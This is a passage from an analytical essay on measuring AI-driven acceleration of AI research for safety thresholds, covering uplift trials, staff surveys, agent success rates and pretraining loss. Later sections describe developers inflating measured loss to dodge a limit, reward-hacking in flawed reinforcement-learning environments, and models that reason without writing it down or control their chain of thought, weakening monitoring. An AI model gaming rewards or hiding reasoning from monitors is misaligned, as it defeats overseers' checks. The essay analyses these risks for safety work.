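Even so, a rate has advantages that neither human baselines nor index scores have. No person has to attempt the tasks, and *r* has no upper limit, so a developer could set thresholds at 2, 4 and 8 without defining a level above the best human researcher. A rate might also detect partial automation, which a test of whether a model can replace researchers would miss. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company had argued from its models' inability to automate research and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

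The levels can also have a practical meaning. Suppose a developer releases a new generation every 20 weeks and needs eight weeks to test it and prepare safeguards. At twice the pace, generations arrive every ten weeks and the safety staff have two weeks to spare. At four times the pace, generations arrive every five weeks and the staff can't finish in time. The developer would then have a reason to draw a line between 2 and 4 that had nothing to do with human performance on a benchmark, whereas no comparable argument exists for an index score of 165. It could also raise the line by speeding up its safety work, perhaps with the same AI.

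The remaining difficulty is measuring the capability itself. Anthropic uses an index, which needs tests that the newest models have not saturated. Mythos 5.1 scored 162. If the best model a year earlier scored exactly 133, the gain is 29 points and, against a baseline of 15, *r* is 1.9. The gain is 25 points and *r* is 1.7 at the lower end of the interval for Mythos 5.1, rising to 36 points and 2.4 at the upper end. The shortage of hard tests alone can therefore put the result on either side of the threshold, even if everyone agrees about the baseline and the causes.

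Saturation affects *s*₁ much more than *s*₀, because there were plenty of suitable tests for the models of 2024 and 2025. Harder tests would help, but the slope would then depend on how well the maintainers had linked the new tests to the old ones. dprkay also raises the possibility that, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can do, an index tends to produce straight lines whatever the true trend, which would hide real acceleration.

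The tests that remain usable also cover a limited kind of work. METR confined its estimate to well-specified tasks and was unsure how far the result applied to broader abilities. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues, also at METR, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Measuring a rate of progress removes the need for a human comparison, but it still requires tasks that someone can score. Developers could avoid the shortage of tests by measuring how fast a quantity that does not saturate in the same way, such as pretraining loss, changes. They would then have to show that a faster fall in loss meant a faster rise in the abilities they were worried about.

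## Uplift to research teams

Anthropic's acceleration criterion applies only if faster progress plausibly comes from automation, and METR could not publish most of its reasons for thinking that it does. A more direct approach is to measure *uplift*, the factor by which AI increases how much researchers get done. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is already based on uplift, since it is defined as the equivalent of a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Like the rate of progress, uplift has no built-in maximum, so a developer could set further thresholds at factors of 5, 20 and 100.

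### Four quantities with one name

"Uplift" can mean the time AI saves on a task, the increase in one person's output, the equivalent speedup of research labor, or the speedup of overall progress. These can differ widely for the same tool. In a hypothetical case, a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week writing code and 20 on other work. With AI, writing the same code takes a tenth of the time, and the researcher now spends 16 hours a week on code and 24 on other work.

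| Quantity | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on a coding task | ten hours' work takes one | 10 |
| Output per person, counted in code | 10 × 16/20 | 8 |
| Equivalent speedup of research labor | √(8 × 1.2) | 3.1 |
| Speedup of overall progress | (1 + √3.1) / 2 | 1.4 |

The equivalent speedup of labor is how many times faster this researcher would have to do everything, including reading and thinking, to be as useful without AI as with it. The calculation treats code and other work as equally important, and takes the geometric mean of an eightfold increase in code and a 1.2-fold increase in the rest. The last row assumes that algorithms improve with the square root of research labor, because experiments also need computing power. It also assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and half from growth in training compute, which continues at its old pace. Anthropic's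 criterion concerns the resulting figure of 1.4, though a company could truthfully advertise the 10.

A tenfold labor speedup is also worth more than a staff ten times as large, because the members of a larger staff have to coordinate and wait for one another. Cotra compares the speedup to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside.

A reader of the blog run by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that measuring the time saved on current work ignores how AI changes what work a company does. People take on tasks they would never have done by hand, and a tenfold time saving on a task that was not worth doing has little value. The labor speedup handles this better, though the reader finds it imperfect too. Researchers who did everything ten times as fast without AI would still write less code than researchers with AI, because coding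 would take them more effort relative to their other work.

### Trials with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each of a set of tasks they were going to do. Without random assignment, the comparison would have been misleading, because people choose AI for the work it does well. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Although the models in that trial are long out of date, the gap between belief and measurement still matters to anyone who relies on researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

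METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that newer models did speed developers up materially in a follow-up, but METR now considers the method unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. With AI, five take one hour each and five take three, so the total falls from 40 hours to 20, a speedup of 2. If the developer withholds the five tasks that AI helps most, the trial finds a speedup of only 1.3.

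Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. If a task takes two hours by hand and three hours with an agent, a developer who runs three agents side by side finishes three tasks in three hours instead of six, even though AI appears to slow down each task. METR has been exploring other methods, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. A transcript shows what the agent did, but someone still has to estimate how long a person would have taken.

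Even a perfect trial of this design measures only the time saved on tasks and does not directly measure the pace of research. Companies could still use trials to see whether AI speeds up safety research as much as work on capabilities, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They add that trials take significantly more effort than surveys or benchmark tests.

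### Asking the staff

Anthropic relied on the easier method, a survey of 16 of its researchers, when it ruled out entry-level automation by Claude Opus 4.6. In a May 2026 review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR objected to the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

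Even if 16 randomly chosen researchers all answered no, about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree, at the usual 95% confidence level. A bigger sample would reduce that uncertainty, but it would not correct an error that all the respondents shared, like the one the developers made in 2025. Outsiders could not check the answers either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's risk report relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including the survey. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, such as METR's own evaluations.

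Surveys that ask for a numerical estimate of uplift have produced very different results. According to *wunan's Shortform* on LessWrong, an Anthropic system card gives a median uplift of 2 among heavy users and a mean above 3. The gap implies that a few people reported very large gains. By November, according to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12. Developers in METR's first trial thought their work took 0.8 times as long with AI, when it took 1.2 times as long. If Anthropic staff overestimate by the same factor, their true uplift would be about 8. Nobody knows whether that correction applies to other people using much better models.

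OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If a team of six with agents is worth a team of ten without them, the uplift is 10/6, or about 1.7. This is far below 12, even though a gain in headcount is worth less than the same gain in speed. Some of the difference may come from the companies or from the wording, since respondents may have assumed that they could choose which colleagues to lose, or that they would keep access to older agents. A threshold of 5 would fall between the two companies' answers, and nobody could tell how much of the difference was due to the AI.

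### Counting the agents' work

Companies also have records of what their researchers do with AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an agent's running time) for every workday of human labor. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. In a second report under the same main title, published on November 18, OpenAI said that by October researchers' agents ran for an average of 5.7 workdays a day, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in August.

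*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much, which few people would take to mean that OpenAI's lawyers had become 13 times as productive. These increases don't measure uplift, because an agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

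Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may have come from researchers learning to hand over more suitable tasks, rather than from better models. The September report left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, which would make its rates too high if those tasks failed more often than others.

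An agent's success rate can be used to estimate roughly how much time it saves. Suppose that a task takes a person three hours, that instructing the agent and checking its work takes 20 minutes, and that a failed attempt saves nothing. With a success rate of 23%, the task takes an average of 2.6 hours of human time, a speedup of 1.1. At 46%, it takes just under two hours, a speedup of 1.5, so doubling the success rate here raises the speedup by much less than a factor of two.

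The rates also varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs but only 25% of those involving writing the code that serves models to users. On the same assumptions, monitoring becomes 3.1 times as fast and writing serving code 1.2 times as fast. Someone who used to split their time equally between the two would finish the same workload 1.7 times as fast. If monitoring took no time, this would rise only to 2.3 times.

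According to the *bottleneck argument*, the work that AI does badly limits the total gain, however well AI does everything else. OpenAI expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and it warns that computing power may also limit progress. In August, high-level planning still accounted for a tiny fraction of what its agents wrote. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which may mean that AI's weaknesses already limit the gain less than they did.

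### From lines of code to research labor

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR used the figure to estimate the equivalent speedup of research labor, and argued that coding agents alone plausibly bring that speedup above 2x.

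In the simplest version, researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the value of their research is

(code output)^0.5 × (other output)^0.5

If code output rises eightfold and nothing else changes, value rises by a factor of √8, or 2.8. Provided researchers divide their time sensibly, this factor depends very little on the *elasticity of substitution* between code and everything else, which measures how well more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The elasticity is zero if research needs the two in fixed proportions and rises as one becomes a better replacement for the other.

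| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speedup needed for eightfold code | Share of time then spent coding | Labor speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

When code is a poor substitute for other research work, researchers shift their time away from coding, so they produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding enormously faster. When code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding and need only a modest speedup, so the two effects nearly cancel. If the elasticity of substitution were zero, code output could never more than double, because even instant coding would free only the half of the week now spent on it. The eightfold increase rules out this strictest form of the bottleneck argument if all the new code is useful.

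That condition is doubtful. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If the same job now takes 1.8 times as many lines, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold and the labor speedup is 2.1. If half of the remaining code was also hardly needed, the speedup falls to 1.5. The result also depends on how much time researchers used to spend coding. If it was 30% of their time instead of half, the original eightfold increase gives a speedup of only 1.9. However, the calculation leaves out any help with reading, planning or analysis, which would raise the estimate. The eightfold figure makes a labor speedup above 2 plausible, but Anthropic would have to examine what the code does to establish it.

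### From research labor to overall progress

Cotra works backward, asking how much AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress there, as METR's assessment suggests.

The first step concerns algorithms, which have to provide all the extra progress if training compute keeps growing at its old pace. If *f* is their share of normal progress, they must improve faster by a factor of

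*k* = (1 + *f*) / *f*

If *f* is one half, *k* is 3, as in Anthropic's effective-compute example, and if *f* is two thirds, *k* is 2.5. Cotra estimates the same range, 2.5 to 3, but the post widens it to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

In the second step, Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute matter about equally, which is close to the weights in the model Tadepalli used. Algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labor when compute is fixed, so speeding up progress by a factor of *k* requires speeding up labor by *k*². For a *k* of 2 to 3, labor has to speed up by a factor of 4 to 9.

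Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose research labor normally has to grow by half each year to offset the loss of easy ideas, and hiring provides that growth. A year in which algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast uses up two and a half years' worth of easy ideas. Hiring covers one of those years, so AI has to cover the other year and a half, which multiplies the 6.25 from the second step by 1.5^1.5, or about 1.8, and gives about 11. The growth rate is invented, but the example shows how a few months of acceleration could push the required speedup to around 10.

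Cotra calls the figure very uncertain and observes that it matches the staff's own reports of 12 surprisingly well. The match is weak support, because the calculation can produce almost any number in that region. Its most sensitive input is the exponent on labor, λ. In general, the required speedup is *k*^(1/λ):

| Exponent on labor (λ) | *k* = 2 | *k* = 2.5 | *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
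| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

With *k* at 2.5, an exponent of 0.7 means that researchers must have become about 4 times as fast, while 0.3 means about 21 times. The speedups in the table range from under 3 times to almost 40, and they don't account for ideas getting harder to find.

A developer that measured uplift for a safety framework would need the opposite conversion, from labor to progress, and would face the same uncertainty. Suppose it found a labor speedup of exactly 10 and knew that algorithms supplied half of progress. Overall progress would be 3 times as fast with an exponent of 0.7, 2.1 times with 0.5 and 1.5 times with 0.3. The developer would therefore cross a threshold of doubled progress with an exponent of 0.5 but not with 0.3. The labor speedup of 2.8 estimated from lines of code gives an overall speedup of only 1.3 with an exponent of 0.5, so Anthropic's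 code output from the spring is not enough by itself to show that progress doubled.

Changes in research compute matter too, as Tadepalli argued about METR's attribution. With *k* at 2.5 and an exponent of 0.5, the required labor speedup would fall from 6.3 to 3.1 if Anthropic had doubled its compute for experiments over the same period.

The formula may also be wrong, because it allows enough labor to make up for any shortage of compute. If labor and compute complement each other more strongly, faster labor soon stops helping. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinitely fast researchers could only double the rate of algorithmic progress, and *k* could never reach 2.5 without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues list experimental compute as one possible bottleneck in their economic model of self-improvement, along with human labor, data, and the compute for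 running and training models. A labor speedup of 50 could therefore be alarming in a company with plenty of spare compute but fairly harmless in one without it.

### When nobody works without AI

These conversions at least start from a meaningful comparison. Uplift is the ratio of the work people do with AI to the work they would do without it. As AI takes over more of the research, people do less of it on their own, so the work they would do without AI becomes harder to measure. The developers who refused to give METR the tasks best suited to AI were an early sign of this problem.

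The "without AI" baseline also changes over time. OpenAI reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Agents now do much of this work, attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. A researcher who lost access to AI tomorrow would also lack human help that was available in 2024. They might be out of practice at coding and would face a far larger codebase, much of it written by AI. The measured uplift would therefore rise even if the AI stayed the same.

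The uplift ratio becomes unstable near full automation. Suppose AI does 99 of every 100 units of a company's research, and the researchers do the other unit, which is all they could do without AI. The uplift is 100. If AI then takes over half of the researchers' work and half of them leave, the company does the same research at the same speed, but the uplift rises to 200 because the remaining researchers could do only half a unit alone. When the last researcher leaves, the ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. Thresholds at 100 and 200 would therefore reflect changes in the company's staffing rather than in the ability of its AI.

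A developer could compare against a fixed point in the past, as OpenAI does by referring to its researchers' situation in 2024, which keeps the ratio finite. But nobody can observe how the staff of 2024 would have handled the research problems of 2028, so the developer could only compare the pace of progress in 2024 and 2028. This is another measure of the rate of progress, with the same difficulties in choosing a reference period and identifying causes.

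Some other measures need no such comparison. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs, and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than labor. They argue that no single metric is enough, but that several together can offset one another's weaknesses. Anthropic estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic weights each task by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Such measures are well suited to tracking automation up to expert level, but a share cannot exceed 100%, so they will saturate at about the point where higher thresholds would begin.

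### Restoring the comparison

A company could restore the missing comparison by withholding AI from some of its projects. If AI makes researchers ten times as fast and a tenth of them work without it, the company loses 9% of its effective research labor. With an exponent of 0.5 on research labor, its algorithmic progress slows by about 5% during the trial. That seems acceptable for a company deciding whether it has crossed its top threshold. A company can also require its staff to take part, which METR could not.

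Precision is a bigger problem, because research projects vary so much. Suppose the output of otherwise similar projects typically differs from the average by a factor of 2.7 in either direction. With ten projects in each group, a measured uplift of 5 would have a 95% interval from about 2 to 12. Narrowing the interval to within a factor of 1.3 of the estimate would take about 110 projects in each group.

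Projects within one company also affect one another. After August 7, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure environments, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59% within a week. Researchers moved most of that compute to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline. A trial could cause a similar shift. Suppose two equal groups each start with 100 units of compute, and AI makes researchers four times as fast. The group without AI runs fewer experiments and uses only 60 units, so the other 40 go to the group with AI. With an exponent of 0.5, the group with AI makes three times as much progress as the other. Yet giving AI to the whole company would only double its progress, because there would be no second group to take compute from. The company could prevent this by fixing each group's compute in advance. It would be harder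 to stop the group without AI from benefiting from tools and results that AI had produced for everyone else, and that benefit would make the uplift look too small.

Varying the quality of the AI avoids the worst of these problems. A company could compare teams using its newest model with teams using the previous one. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the comparison would still make sense after teams of agents had replaced people. The company could also multiply the results across generations. If each of five generations doubled research output compared with the one before, the total would be a 32-fold increase, and only the first comparison would need people working without AI. If each step had an independent margin of error of a factor of 1.3, the total would lie between about 18 and 58.

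This measures how much more research one AI system supports than another, which is no longer uplift in the original sense. It is arguably closer to what a framework needs, because it bears on whether AI progress can accelerate itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that progress in AI capabilities would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labor and training compute, if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. From reported uplift among engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it has been rising. Over ten points, productivity would increase by a factor of 2.4 at 9% per point and by a factor of 4 at 15%. A trial with 110 projects in each group could just barely distinguish these rates, and the result would provide evidence about danger that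 an index score alone does not.

The 15% comes from a rough calibration and marks only one level. Someone would also have to score the research, including the choice of problems. The return on each point can change with every generation, so a company would have to repeat the trial each time. If generations arrived every five weeks, each project would have five weeks to produce a result before the newer of the two models was out of date.

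## Pretraining loss as a shared limit

Capability indices, rates of progress and uplift trials all need work that someone can score. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it can be calculated without a scorer by comparing the predictions with the actual text. Developers have long tracked it, mostly for their own use. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to support the proposal to base shared safety standards on this measure.

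### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, it works through a huge body of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model so that it gives more probability to the token that actually follows. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a score. If the model gave the correct tokens in a text of *n* tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is

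*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

This average is the *cross-entropy loss*, and lower is better. *Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power *L*, so the loss is also the log-perplexity. *Pretraining loss* is a model's loss after pretraining and before any later stage.

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average to a loss of 0.77. The perplexity is 2.15, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

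Small differences in loss add up over a long text. If the loss falls by 0.08, the correct token typically gets about 8% more probability. Over 1,000 tokens, the probability of the whole text rises by a factor of *e*⁸⁰, a number with 35 digits.

A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a program can use its predictions to store likely tokens in fewer bits. The three tokens above would take about 3.3 bits in all. Pachocki thinks most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of text. A model can compress text only by finding regularities in it, some of which are hard to find. For example, working out what a computer program does helps a model predict the output printed below it.

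### The case for loss

A model could get a low loss on text it had memorised, so developers measure loss on *held-out* text, which they keep out of training. OpenAI uses its own code, and its staff joke that a model is its loss on that code. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a conversation among OpenAI staff, quotes one of them calling the codebase a very good held-out set because the company knows it isn't public.

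This measure doesn't require timing experts on long tasks, and the text itself supplies the correct answers. It can also measure ability above expert level, because text records many things that its writers learned only by trying them, such as the results of experiments. A model that could predict those results would know more than the writers did beforehand.

The scale has a floor, because even a perfect predictor could not know which of two equally good variable names a programmer would choose. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows where the floor is. If it were 0.60 on OpenAI's code, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half the error that any model could still remove. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove about a sixth.

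*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks a similar surge of advances in pretraining itself could come as early as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that AI would contribute to those advances.

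Which capabilities to expect in that window is a separate question. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

Averaging the loss over tokens is one reason such predictions are hard. Suppose the loss on a 1,000-token program falls by 0.01 nats per token, or 10 nats in total. The same drop could come from making every token about 1% more likely, including the brackets and spaces, or from making only ten tokens 2.7 times as likely, and those ten may be the ones that depend on understanding a subtle bug.

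### OpenAI's curve

Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. The loss fell quickly starting with GPT-5.3.

METR measured the change two days after Pachocki's article appeared. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the newer pace, compared with almost three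 years at the older one.

If developers measured their acceleration thresholds in loss, a factor of seven would be well above both Anthropic's threshold of 2 and OpenAI's of 5. But Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a break at the same time. The opposite happened in 2024, when the Epoch index sped up while OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat. A developer tracking only the loss or only the Epoch index would have missed either the 2024 acceleration or whatever happened in 2026.

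Three METR researchers suggested an explanation on December 5, in a research note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. They think that models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many tokens to reach an answer. Progress in the second ability can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. Suppose an older model needs 2,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem and a newer one, with a lower loss, needs 1,000. An index with no token limit gives them the same score. This would explain the mismatch, but it remains a hypothesis.

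The sudden fall may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it had not been able to use before. gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation.

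The overall fall in loss is consistent with OpenAI catching up. From GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to the 0.76 model in about the autumn of 2026, the loss fell by 0.23, or roughly 0.06 a year. That is nearly three times the rate before February and well under half the rate since. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall should slow when the backlog runs out, but it may not slow at all if AI is speeding up the research. The next few models will be better evidence than the current curve, which has only a handful of points since February.

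Part of the curve's shape could come from the measurement. OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the curve is corrected for this.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 and published Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

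One is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
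| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points, about a year and a half of progress at the index's earlier pace of 15 points a year, but their losses differ by only 0.002. Pachocki had acknowledged that loss does not reflect advances outside pretraining, and proposed basing limits on "perplexity and other measurements". The figures are therefore a strong argument against a limit on loss alone, but a much weaker one against Pachocki's proposal.

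How much a limit on loss would slow progress depends on how fast models can improve without better pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its pretraining loss and its release date:

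score = *a* − *b* × loss + *c* × years

The coefficient *c*, the yearly gain at a fixed loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so models at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The formula fits well (*R*² of 0.90), so loss is highly informative about ability once the release date is known.

If the same holds for the leading companies' models, capping the loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov warns that it may not hold, especially once a cap forces companies to improve their models without lowering the loss. OpenAI's history is a reason to expect more than 6.9 points a year. OpenAI released o3 about 11 months after GPT-4o, and the gain between them was about 24 points a year at almost constant loss. That comparison is rough, because it uses Anthropic's index instead of Epoch's, and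 the invention of reasoning models may have been a one-time jump. But a cap would give every company a strong reason to look for another.

Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that later training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build even smarter systems without breaking the limit. In that case, a cap on loss would not prevent the recursive self-improvement that the highest thresholds are meant to catch.

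### Raising the loss on purpose

Developers normally want the lowest loss they can get, but under a limit, a developer with a strong model would want its measured loss to be high. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan argues that changes to the training set-up could raise a model's measured loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

Larsen et al. and Ivanov both give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, because it gives zero probability to any token that contains a Z and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

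A developer could do the same thing less crudely. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69, and the developer trains it to give one token in every hundred only a thousandth of its usual probability. Each of those tokens adds ln 1,000, or 6.9, to the total, which raises the average by 0.069. The measured loss is now about 0.76, so the model appears to be outside the window where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, though its knowledge is essentially intact. Later training could restore the usual probabilities.

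The rule-out problem also applies to pretraining loss. A low loss shows that a model predicts well, but a model with a high loss might still predict better after a little more training. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training algorithms and data, and train the model further to bring out anything the company has hidden. They expect auditors to catch blatant cheating. Changes that a company might make for good reasons, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, are harder to judge because it may be unclear whether they count as cheating.

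### Where the effort would go

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. If a reinforcement learning task is badly designed, cheating may be the easiest way for a model to succeed. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

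However, a model that predicts text better can also be harder to monitor. Developers monitor models partly by reading their *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models with lower pretraining loss reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write in their chain of thought. Either change can make this monitoring less reliable, although the paper calls both of its measures imperfect.

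Loss is therefore linked to safety in a way that an abstract index score isn't. A lower loss is a reason to trust a model's written reasoning less, whatever else the model can do. But the finding shows only the direction of this relationship, so a developer can't use it to work out the loss at which monitoring would stop working.

### One limit for several laboratories

A shared limit on pretraining loss has to mean the same thing at every company, but published losses aren't directly comparable because loss is an average per token and companies divide text into tokens differently. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000. Suppose one company divides a text into 400 tokens and another divides it into 300, and both companies' models give the whole text the same probability, with a total loss of 300. The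 first company would report a loss of 0.75 and the second 1.0, though the models predict the text equally well.

Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this, since both models then have a loss of 0.25 per character. Ivanov made this kind of correction before comparing open-weight models.

The choice of test text causes more trouble because OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code. Readers can therefore compare the slopes of the two curves but not the values, oaoage notes. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the earlier years, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

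Even if all models were tested on the same text, the choice of text would favour some over others. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) notes that held-out data mixes many kinds of language, and provides a benchmark that measures 546 of them separately. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.6 on code and 2.0 on prose, and model B has 0.7 and 1.8. If the test is 80% code, A scores 0.88 and B scores 0.92. If it is half code, A scores 1.30 and B scores 1.25. A limit of 0.90 on the first test would stop A and allow B, while a limit of 1.27 on the second would do the reverse.

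Differences in training data make this problem worse. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient. They judged the models on benchmarks because they thought loss on one fixed text could not fairly compare models trained on different data. If most pretraining progress comes from data, a shared loss limit would have to compare models trained on different data, which is where loss comparisons are least reliable.

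Ivanov's results are more encouraging. Ivanov tested open-weight models from several developers and found that it mattered little whether loss was measured on code, web pages or a mixture of other text. At least for those models, this answers the complaint that OpenAI's curve is misleading because recent models train on more code. Results on individual sets of text agreed less well, so a shared test would need a broad mixture.

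Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could build such a test quite easily. Running it would take more care, because a laboratory that had the text could train on it. An outside body would have to keep the text secret, and the laboratory would have to let that body see the probabilities from its unreleased models, which is considerably more access than METR had at Anthropic.

### A limit without a known danger

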